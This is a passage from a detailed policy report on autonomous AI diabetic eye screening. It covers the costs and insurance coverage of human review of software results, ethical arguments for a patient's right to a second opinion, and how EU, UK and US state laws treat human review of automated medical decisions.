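| Eye doctor examines her later | $9.35 | $30.00 | $39.35 |
| Physician reads the photographs instead of the software | $0 | $6.08 | $6.08 |

On these figures, a reading costs about as much as an examination, which can reveal much more. The patient may still prefer the reading if the nearest eye doctor is two hours away or has no appointments for months.

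The last row shows what happens if she asks for a human reader before the test. This option costs her and Medicare the least, but the clinic earns $16.37 less and may lose the payment altogether if it also bills for an office visit that day. She would also have to wait for the result.

### The price of each extra case

In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the software gives 8,291 negative results, and a physician who reads the photographs behind all of them finds about 102 of the 128 cases the software missed. At $30.39 each, those readings cost about $252,000, or about $2,460 per extra case. Testing all 10,000 people with the software costs $467,600 and finds 872 cases, or about $536 per case. The extra cases cost more than four times as much because the physician has to read about 81 sets of photographs to find one.

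The table compares some other ways to spend the money, using the same accuracy assumptions.

| What the money buys | Cost | Extra cases found | Cost per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician reads every negative | $252,000 | 102 | $2,460 |
| The same, but the physician tends to miss what the software missed | $252,000 | 51 | $4,920 |
| 5% of patients with a negative result ask; average risk | $12,600 | 5 | $2,460 |
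| 5% ask; three times the average risk | $12,600 | 15 | $820 |
| 5% ask; half the average risk | $12,600 | 2–3 | $4,920 |
| Software tests about 5,400 more people | $252,000 | 470 | $536 |

The $2,460 leaves out the cost of specialist examinations, including those for false alarms. Reading every negative sends about 408 healthy people to a specialist along with the 102 who have the disease. At $150 per examination, this adds $76,500 and raises the cost to about $3,200 per extra case, without counting travel, lost pay or worry. The $2,460 is also based on everyone with a corrected result attending. If only half do, that cost doubles for each ill patient who reaches a specialist.

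Other omissions make review look too expensive. Part of the $30.39 pays for taking the photographs, which a reviewer would not need to retake. Trained graders could do the work for about $155,000 at the staff rate of $18.70. If they were as accurate as the physician, each extra case found would cost about $1,500. The calculation also leaves out the value of the sight that earlier treatment might save and of the reassurance from a correct negative result.

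Severity matters most. In the IDx-DR trial, only one of the 25 people the software missed had sight-threatening disease on the reading centre's photographs. If the same share applies here, about five of the 128 missed cases are that serious, and the physician would find about four of them, at a cost of roughly $60,000 each. One case is too few for a reliable estimate, but it suggests a programme should not assume that all 102 extra cases are equally urgent.

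Reviewing positive results looks much better financially. A physician can read all 1,709 for about $52,000, and if the physician's answer is final, 969 fewer people see a specialist. At $150 per examination, that saves about $145,000. However, 174 of those 969 people have the disease. A payer that considered only next year's bills would choose this review, even though it finds fewer cases than the software alone.

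At these rates, the software also looks expensive in this example. A physician who read all 10,000 sets of photographs would cost $303,900 and find 800 cases. The software finds 72 more for an extra $163,700, or about $2,270 per additional case, and raises 387 more false alarms. Its main advantages for the patient are that the result arrives during the appointment and that the clinic does not need to find a reader.

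### Medicaid, private insurance and public programmes

Medicare's rate does not bind other US insurers. Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, varies by state. Under Alabama Medicaid's *New Coverage for procedure code 92229* (2025), a clinic gets $28.08 for the software test, 60% of the national Medicare rate. It can bill once a year for each patient aged 22 or over who has diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The coverage applies to tests from October 2023.

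If a clinic in Alabama pays a software company $25 per test, it has about $3 of the Medicaid payment left for staff, the camera and everything else. That would not cover a physician's review at $30.39, and Medicaid patients are among those least able to pay for one themselves. The low Medicaid rate may also discourage clinics from offering the test.

Anthem's *Retinal Telescreening Systems* (2025), a commercial insurer's policy, lists all three codes. Anthem considers remote or automated screening medically necessary once a year for eligible people with diabetes, as an alternative to screening by an ophthalmologist or optometrist. It considers all other outpatient uses of these systems not medically necessary. A second reading of the same photographs could count as one of those other uses, so a patient should ask about coverage before agreeing to pay. Anthem also warns that listing a code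 does not guarantee payment, which depends on the member's plan.

Public programmes can pay for the whole grading process instead of for each reading. In England, patients pay nothing for NHS diabetic eye screening, and the programme decides which photographs get a second reading. Tran and colleagues describe a study at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national programme. Retina specialists reread photographs that the software had referred and judged that only 387 of 602 (64%) needed referral.

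Patients in such programmes do not need to know a billing code or find $30 to have their photographs reread. The programme still has to pay the readers and may ration their time. A patient in England whose photographs were not selected for a second reading has no insurance claim to make and may have no obvious way to buy a second reading from the programme.

### What patients would pay themselves

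Most patients may not want to pay for an AI eye test. In one study in Tran and colleagues' review, 32% of patients said they would pay, on average €28. If that average covers only the patients willing to pay, it comes to about €9 across all patients. People also often say in surveys that they would pay for something, then decline when they get the bill.

The question was about the test, not a human check of its result. Some patients who refuse to pay for software might gladly pay for a doctor's review, particularly after a worrying result. Others might feel that the clinic should have given them a reliable answer in the first place. A clinic could test this by offering reviews at different prices to randomly chosen groups and recording how many people buy one.

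People already pay to have heart recordings reviewed, and AliveCor charges $39 for a cardiologist's report. But its customers chose to buy a device and may be wealthier than the average patient at a diabetes clinic. They can also send a recording when they have palpitations, which gives them a specific reason to pay. A patient with a negative eye test and no symptoms has little basis for deciding whether to pay for a review.

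A fee also affects which patients ask for a review. If those who can afford it have better access to care and lower risk, the reader finds fewer cases per hour, as in the half-risk row of the table. If the fee mainly discourages people with little reason to worry, the reader finds more. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is stronger for autonomous eye tests.

### What clinics, makers and insurers gain

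A clinic gets the same $46.76 whether or not a person checks the photographs, so each free review reduces its income. The clinic may also gain from a completed test through quality scores, because the Merit-based Incentive Payment System, which adjusts physicians' Medicare payments, gives credit for diabetic eye examinations read by AI. A human review adds nothing to that credit if the software's result already counts. CMS plans to end the traditional version of the scheme by 2031, according to *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule to Accelerate Value-Based Prevention* (Pennic, 2026).

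Payment affects whether clinics adopt AI screening. Digital Diagnostics says that after the FDA authorised its test in 2018, prospective customers asked whether they would be paid, and many hesitated to invest. In studies reviewed by Tran and colleagues, start-up costs deterred some practices. German practices saw simple billing, financial incentives and the option to borrow a camera as reasons to adopt the software. Some health workers there also suspected commercial motives behind it.

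A maker that charges per test earns more when clinics test more people. CMS has raised concerns about such charges, and Discoveries in Health Policy explains that they could be an incentive to use the software more often. The maker earns nothing from a review unless it also sells reviews, and every result a reviewer overrules could lead to a complaint about its product.

Liability gives makers a reason to welcome review. Digital Diagnostics says the creator of an autonomous AI assumes liability for it. A company that might have to compensate a patient for missed disease would benefit if a reviewer caught the mistake within a week. But the company might worry that patients or courts would see the option of review as a sign that the software was unreliable.

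Insurers save money immediately by refusing to pay for two readings, while the benefit of finding a missed case may take years to appear. A private insurer may have lost the patient to a competitor by then. Medicare keeps most of its patients for life, so it has a stronger financial reason to prevent blindness, but its billing edits contain no exception for patients who ask for a human review.

### Whether it is fair to charge

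If the software misses a haemorrhage in two patients and only one can afford the $30 review, that patient learns about the disease and gets treatment, while the other waits until next year's test. The charge is hardest to defend when the clinic introduced the software to help people who could not easily see a specialist, because those who cannot pay are left with only the software's result.

The case against free review for everyone is that readers are scarce. If each reading takes two minutes, checking all 8,291 negatives takes a physician about 276 hours. The physician could spend that time on patients who have tested positive and are waiting for treatment. Spending the same money on software tests for people who have not been screened could also find more than four times as many cases. This estimate assumes that those people are as likely to have the disease as the first 10,000 and that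 they turn up, which may require reminders, transport or evening clinics.

That is a good argument against having a physician reread every negative result in places where many people with diabetes go unscreened, but a much weaker one for charging the few patients who ask for a review. If 5% of those with a negative result asked, the readings would take about 14 hours and cost $12,600, or $1.26 for each of the 10,000 people screened. Even if 20% asked, the cost would be about $5 per person screened. An insurer could add that amount to the rate it pays for the software test and require the clinic to provide reviews at no extra charge.

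Free review on request would still favour patients who know about it and feel able to ask. Clinics could reduce this gap by offering review directly to people at higher risk. A clinic that has to charge could waive the fee for patients on low incomes and refund it whenever the reader finds disease that the software missed. The refund alone would not be enough, because some patients cannot pay $30 up front.

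## Whether patients have a right to human review

A patient with a right to a human review can insist on one even if the clinic stops offering free reviews. Ethicists have defended such a right in several forms. European and UK law comes closest to granting it, though it is unclear how far that law covers screening results. Most US patients can at best expect to learn that their clinic used AI.

### Four different claims

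Suppose software clears a woman's retinal photographs and she is not satisfied. She could claim a right to:

- know that software read the photographs and no person did
- contest the result, by saying why it may be wrong and getting an answer
- get a second opinion from an independent reader, without having to show that anything is wrong
- refuse the software and have a person read the photographs instead.

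A clinic can honour one of these claims and deny the others. For example, it may post a sign in the waiting room saying that software reads the photographs, but give the patient nobody to talk to. Holm (2024), a doctor and professor of bioethics, lists all four as separate needs in his lecture slides, with knowledge of the AI's involvement as the minimum. Patients seem to want more than that. In *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, focus group participants wanted to be able to opt out of AI and to dispute or correct its recommendations.

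### Refusing the software

In 2020 Holm and the philosopher Thomas Ploug argued that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis altogether. They gave three reasons:

- Physicians help patients work out what they want from their care and act on it.
- AI systems can be biased, and nobody may be able to see how they reached a result.
- A patient can have rational concerns about what widespread AI will do to health care and society.

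Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, emphasize concerns about society most. They see the right to refuse mainly as protecting the patient as a citizen, who may act on political worries about AI if those worries are rational and meet the standards of public debate.

One critic accepted the right but rejected that condition, because someone would have to judge whether a patient's ideology or religion was rational enough. The critic based the right on personal autonomy and social pluralism instead. The right would not apply if honouring it forced a physician to cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, cost too much, or deprived other patients of adequate care.

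These limits would rarely matter in a US eye clinic that can send photographs to a remote reader, but they could matter a great deal in a tuberculosis programme that uses software because it has no radiologists. The critic's version is easier to apply because staff can check whether a reader is available but have no good way to assess a patient's politics.

*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out that a right to refuse is also of little use without an alternative. One respondent to the survey in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* asked what would happen if AI reading became normal and people lost the skill to do the reading themselves. Another worried that asking for consent could shift responsibility for the AI from staff to patients.

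The legal case for a right to refuse AI is weaker than the ethical one. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, which discusses NHS care, patients can refuse treatment for any reason, but professionals generally decide how to process samples and which tests to run. It is unclear whether a patient could forbid the use of AI to analyse a tissue slide. A patient at an eye clinic may likewise be free to refuse the photographs but not to choose who or what reads them.

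### What a patient needs in order to contest a result

A patient who can only say "I disagree" has little chance of changing a result. *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) therefore lists 13 pieces of information, in four groups, that a clinic should be able to provide. The last column of this table applies them to an eye test.

| What the patient may contest | What the patient needs to know | Example |
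|---|---|---|
| Use of personal data | The types of data and where they came from | Did the software use only the photographs, or her medical record too? |
| Possible bias | The training data, who labelled them, and which biases someone tested for | Did the developers test it on people of her age and ethnicity? |
| Performance | Accuracy, how testers measured it, the main findings behind the result, the alternatives, and what would reopen the decision | Which spots led to a positive result? Could they be mild disease? |
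| Division of labour | What the AI did, what people did, and who is responsible | Did anyone look at the photographs? Who answers for a missed case? |

Ploug and Holm would require the clinic to tell every patient that AI gave advice, but to provide the rest of this information only if the patient contests the result. They assume that most patients will be satisfied with a health professional's explanation of the diagnosis. After an autonomous test, there may be nobody able to give that explanation, so more patients might need the information and fewer would have help understanding it.

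The requirements are fairly modest. Ploug and Holm argue that the most accurate systems could meet them, because a maker does not have to show step by step how the software calculated its answer. But IDx-DR's outputs, for example, do not include the findings behind its result. A patient who wanted to dispute a particular spot would first need someone to read the photographs. Even with all 13 answers, she would still need someone with the authority to change the result.

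### The argument for a second opinion

A patient who wants a second opinion does not have to build a case against the first one. In their 2023 paper, Ploug and Holm argue for a right to a second opinion from five premises:

1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI diagnosis will inevitably harm some people, because no system is completely accurate and unbiased.
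3. Consent and refusal protect people less effectively than a second opinion.
4. A second opinion is an effective protection against some of the harm.
5. There is no compelling reason not to introduce the right.

Ploug and Holm conclude that patients should have a right to a second opinion whenever AI takes part in their diagnosis. It would be a positive right, meaning that the health system must arrange the second opinion for patients, not just let them look for one. Ploug and Holm admit that a right to protect oneself does not automatically create this duty. They compare the right to a second opinion with informed consent, which is also just one accepted way of protecting a more basic right.

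In response to the objection that doctors also make mistakes, Ploug and Holm argue that a doctor can adapt an explanation to the patient's situation. They regard this as a moral task that AI is unlikely to manage soon. They also expect doctors who work with AI to lose some of their independence and skill. A patient can ask a doctor to reconsider, whereas an AI system that does not change between readings will produce the same result from the same photographs.

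This last difference applies directly to autonomous screening, where repeating the test is a weak check. The argument about doctors' independence applies less well because no doctor takes part in the original reading, but it becomes relevant when a doctor reviews the result and can see what the software decided.

Ploug and Holm's comparison between getting a second opinion and refusing the software is convincing for negative results. A patient who refuses the software gives up its benefits, including a result during the appointment, while one who gets a second opinion keeps that result and may also learn about disease the software missed.

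A second opinion on a positive result can do harm, because a reviewer with the final say may cancel a correct referral. Whether the right to human review protects patients therefore depends on how the clinic handles disagreements between the AI and the reviewer, which Ploug and Holm do not discuss.

### Whether another AI system could give it

Ploug and Holm think another AI system could provide the second opinion if it is wholly independent of the system that made the diagnosis, but they do not specify what makes two systems independent. They expect competition between makers to keep the price reasonable. For now, they favour letting patients choose between an AI system and a physician, although they think the evidence may eventually justify offering only AI.

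Buying a second system from another company is not enough. Both companies may have trained their software on the same public photographs, with labels from graders who followed the same scale. Even if the systems were trained separately, both would examine the same photographs of the patient, so neither could find a haemorrhage outside the area shown.

A practical test is whether the two systems miss the same patients. If both have sensitivity *s*, and φ is the correlation between their misses among people with the disease, then

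share of the cases missed by one system that the other finds = *s* × (1 − φ).

A φ of 0 means the two systems' misses are unrelated, and a φ of 1 means they miss exactly the same people. In the example of 10,000 people, the software misses 128 cases. A second system with the same 87.2% sensitivity would find about 112 of these if φ were 0, about 56 if it were 0.5, and none if it were 1. The north-east London researchers ran eight systems on the same visits, so their data could show how much the misses overlap.

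Systems can also disagree just because their makers chose different thresholds. Suppose the second system has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 30.5%, the lowest specificity among the most sensitive systems in London. It would contradict the all-clear for about 5,800 of the 8,291 people with a negative result, and only about 2% of those 5,800 would have the disease. Even if the second system were very independent of the first, a patient would learn almost nothing from its result.

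### Accuracy or someone answerable

A woman who asks for a person to look at her photographs may want a more accurate result, which a good second system could help provide. She may instead want someone to explain the result and take responsibility for it. The students in the stress-assessment experiment preferred a doctor to an equally accurate computer, which suggests that people care about more than accuracy.

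Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a machine cannot fully replace the second doctor because a second opinion comes from an equal who can give reasons and respond to objections. If two doctors disagree about a red dot, one can explain why it looks like a haemorrhage and the other may change their mind. A doctor who disagrees with software can only accept or reject its answer. Tools that highlight important parts of an image help the doctor interpret the output, but Kempt and Nagel do not consider this equivalent to giving reasons.

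This contrast may be overstated. Ploug and Holm note in their 2020 paper that health professionals are arguably "black boxes" too, since nobody can fully reconstruct their reasoning. A doctor's explanation of a red dot could be made up after an instant judgement. But the doctor can still look again and can face consequences for a careless answer. A company that accepts liability for its software can compensate a patient for a missed case, but compensation does not give her anyone to discuss her photographs with.

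Researchers could separate the two motives by letting patients choose between a doctor and a second AI system and varying how accurate each is. If most patients switched to the AI once it was clearly more accurate, accuracy would be their main concern. In the meantime, a clinic can ask each patient what they want from the review.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel propose that an autonomous AI system check a physician's initial diagnosis but not settle disputes. If the AI confirms the diagnosis, no further review is needed. If the AI contradicts it, another physician must give a second opinion.

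Kempt and Nagel illustrate the rule with a doctor who asks a reliable colleague for an opinion. The colleague disagrees but dies before they can discuss it. The first doctor should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer defend it or take responsibility for it. Kempt and Nagel think a disagreement with AI leaves the doctor in much the same position.

Autonomous screening reverses the order. The software reads first, and there may be no physician's diagnosis to check. An adapted rule would apply only when someone reviews the software's result. The result would stand if the reviewer agreed with it, and another physician would decide if the reviewer disagreed.

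In the earlier example, a clinic that lets one reviewer overrule positive results cancels about 174 correct referrals. Under the adapted rule, a second, equally accurate physician must also find no disease before a referral is cancelled. The clinic then cancels only about 35 correct referrals and still removes about 755 of the 837 false alarms. In practice, the benefit would be smaller if the two physicians tend to dismiss the same cases.

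However, the rule does not protect patients when the software and the physician make the same mistake, since agreement ends the process, or when nobody reviews their results. It sets out how a clinic settles a disagreement but gives patients no right to start a review.

### Objections from cost, scarcity and accuracy

Having a person review results on request would cost little per patient screened, but letting patients refuse AI screening may cost more, because a clinic might have to keep staff or equipment it would not otherwise need. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which deals with language models, finds claims that would require such parallel arrangements less compelling than those based on privacy or the lack of meaningful human oversight. An eye clinic that already sends ungradable photographs to a human reader would need little extra to honour a refusal.

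Where human readers are scarce, one patient's review may delay another's treatment. Kempt and Nagel exempt areas without doctors from their rule, because they think the duty to provide some care outweighs the risk of a misdiagnosis that nobody can be held responsible for. This is a good reason to let software read first, but it does not settle what should happen afterwards. A clinic in a remote area may be able to send a few photographs to a reader elsewhere, and a tuberculosis programme could offer a sputum test to someone who has a persistent cough despite a low X-ray score.

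The question is most difficult when the software is more accurate than the human reviewer. In the example of 10,000 people, using the human reviewer instead would lead to 72 more missed cases. Ploug and Holm accept this point and argue that patients should also have a right to be offered an AI diagnosis that no doctor can explain, if it is likely to be better for them. One respondent to the *PEG-AI* survey compared patients who reject AI with people who oppose vaccines and may make their own care worse.

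Even if the software is more accurate than a human reader, the human can still find cases it misses, so accuracy is only a weak argument against having a person check a negative result. A patient who refuses the software altogether may well be taking a greater risk. Competent adults can take such risks with their own health, as long as the clinic explains them.

### European Union law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A clinic can make such a decision from health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the clinic relies on consent, it must at least let the patient obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the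 decision. If it relies on a law, suitable safeguards are needed, but Article 22 does not expressly require these to include a human reviewer.

It is uncertain whether a screening result counts as this kind of decision. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, decisions about access to health services can be significant enough, so an all-clear that ends an urgent cancer referral probably qualifies. Under the same guidance, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A clinic might argue that an eye test only informs a family doctor, who makes the decision, but a doctor who passes on the software's result without being able to read the photographs would probably not meet that standard.

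The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about credit scores that producing a score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a screening result that a clinic almost always follows, but the case did not involve health care.

*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* says that neither EU nor Council of Europe law explicitly recognises a patient's right not to be subject to automated medical decisions. It is also unclear whether a patient's right to adequate information requires health professionals to disclose every use of AI. A proposed EU Charter for Digital Patients' Rights would add a right against automated medical decisions and a right to meaningful human contact, according to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*.

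The EU AI Act offers individual patients limited help. It treats most diagnostic software as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and clinics must assign that oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. For medical devices, these duties were due to begin in August 2027, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

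The AI Act also requires people to be told about AI's part in a decision and gives them a right to an explanation of its role. Both protections apply only to uses on a separate list, which includes emergency triage and decisions about who qualifies for public health care, but not diagnostic devices in general. A patient with an eye or breast screening result would therefore probably have neither protection under the AI Act and would have to rely on the GDPR.

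### UK law

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. The new rules make most automated decisions easier to justify but keep tight limits on those that use health data. For these, an organisation still needs either explicit consent or a legal or contractual basis combined with a substantial public interest.

When a significant decision is made without meaningful human involvement, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply whatever the legal basis, so the UK rules are clearer than the GDPR on this point. The rules bind the organisation in charge of the patient's data, usually an NHS trust or a private provider.

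These rules apply most obviously to DERM, the skin cancer software, when a hospital lets it clear patients without human review. In England's eye-screening programme, human graders still read the photographs, so the rules would matter much more there if software began to clear patients on its own.

### US state laws

No US federal law gives patients a general right to have a person review a software result. Patients do have a federal right to copies of their images, which helps those who can find someone to read them. Several states have passed laws on AI in health care, but most of these laws only require a notice.

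California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic, hospital or physician's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The message must disclose the use of AI and explain how to contact a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it.

An autonomous eye test that selects "detected" or "not detected" is probably not generative AI, so AB 3030 would not cover its standard report. It would cover a letter about the result if the clinic had a chatbot write and send it unchecked. Even then, the law would not require the person who answers the patient's call to be able to read a retinal photograph.

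Texas has two relevant laws. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, a health care practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must tell patients about it and review all records created with it. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a health care service or treatment, normally by the time the service begins. An autonomous eye test at a Texas clinic probably falls under both. SB 1188 would not apply to a customer who buys a heart recorder and uses it at home, because no practitioner is involved.

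SB 1188 requires a doctor to review the record, which a doctor can do without examining the photographs behind it. A family doctor might satisfy the law by reading the software's report and checking that it belongs to the right patient. The law therefore may not guarantee a human review of the photographs, even though it could sound as if it does.

Colorado has come closest to giving patients a right to human review. Its original AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* describes opposition from industry, a lawsuit by X.AI in April 2026 and the federal government's move to join the suit. The governor signed a narrower replacement in May, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

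The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated technology that materially influences certain decisions, including those about health care services. An organisation must give notice before using the technology, and can do so with a prominent public notice. If the decision leads to an "adverse outcome" for a person, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision, the technology's role and the person's rights. These rights include "meaningful human review", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

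Its definition of that review requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to override the decision, to consider the available primary evidence, and not to default to the system's output. For an eye test, the primary evidence would presumably be the photographs, so a review in which a doctor only reread the software's report would not meet the definition.

An "adverse outcome" is a decision that denies or restricts access to a service or offers it on much worse terms, a definition that is hard to apply to screening. A negative result that leaves a patient without a referral might qualify, though the clinic could argue that it has denied her nothing. A positive result gives the patient access to a specialist, so someone with a false alarm probably could not demand a review. A patient whom the software has wrongly cleared may also not know that anything adverse has happened.

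Clinics may also be exempt from some of these duties. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) lists organisations covered by HIPAA, which include most clinics, among the law's key exceptions. Patients cannot sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

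The detailed rules were still in draft in late October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the duties take effect at least 12 months after the rules are final. The attorney general's department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. A patient who asks for a review in January may therefore find that the clinic has no procedure for one.

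Colorado is stricter with insurers. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1139* (2026) bars insurers from denying coverage as medically unnecessary solely on the output of an AI system, and requires a licensed clinician or another competent regulated professional to review the case. If software clears a patient's eye photographs and her insurer then uses its own software to deny payment for a specialist because of that result, she has a firmer claim to human review of the denial than of the eye test.

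| Law | Does it cover an autonomous screening result? | Whom it binds | What the patient gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, if the result largely decides what care follows | The clinic or programme | A human reviewer if the clinic relies on consent |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from August 2028 | Makers and clinics | Oversight of the system, but no personal right to a reviewer |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Probably, if the result largely decides what care follows | The clinic or programme | A notice and human intervention |
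| California AB 3030 | Only if generative AI writes the message | Clinics, hospitals and physicians' offices | A notice and a way to contact a person |
| Texas SB 1188 and HB 149 | Probably, when a provider uses the test | Practitioners and providers | A notice |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Perhaps, after a negative result, from January 2027 | Organisations that use the software, with exceptions | A notice, and a reviewer if commercially reasonable |

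### Whether monitoring a programme is human oversight

According to MedTech Dive, ATMON, which monitors Vara's breast-screening software at each site, helped the company meet the AI Act's requirement for continuous human oversight. That requirement will not apply to Vara until August 2028, so regulators have had little opportunity to decide whether monitoring satisfies it.

Monitoring can detect a failing system, but it can't detect that one woman's cancer was missed. Suppose a site screens 1,000 women a week and the software normally clears 60% of them. The weekly figure will usually vary by chance between about 55% and 65%, so the site might set an alarm to go off outside that range. One wrongly cleared woman changes the figure by only 0.1 percentage points. If the software misses the same small number of cancers every week, the figure will still look stable.

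The AI Act does not require a person to check every result, but it does require oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible for oversight must be able, "in any particular situation", to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. A screening programme could meet this requirement by letting a radiologist reopen any mammogram that the software has cleared. If staff can only switch the whole site back to human reading, they probably cannot reverse an individual result.

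Under the GDPR and UK law, whether the safeguards for automated decisions apply depends on whether a person took a meaningful part in the particular decision. A manager who looks at weekly charts takes no part in the decision about any one woman, so this monitoring should not exempt a programme from the safeguards. If they apply, a woman whose mammogram the software clears may be entitled to a human review even when all the site's monitoring figures are normal.
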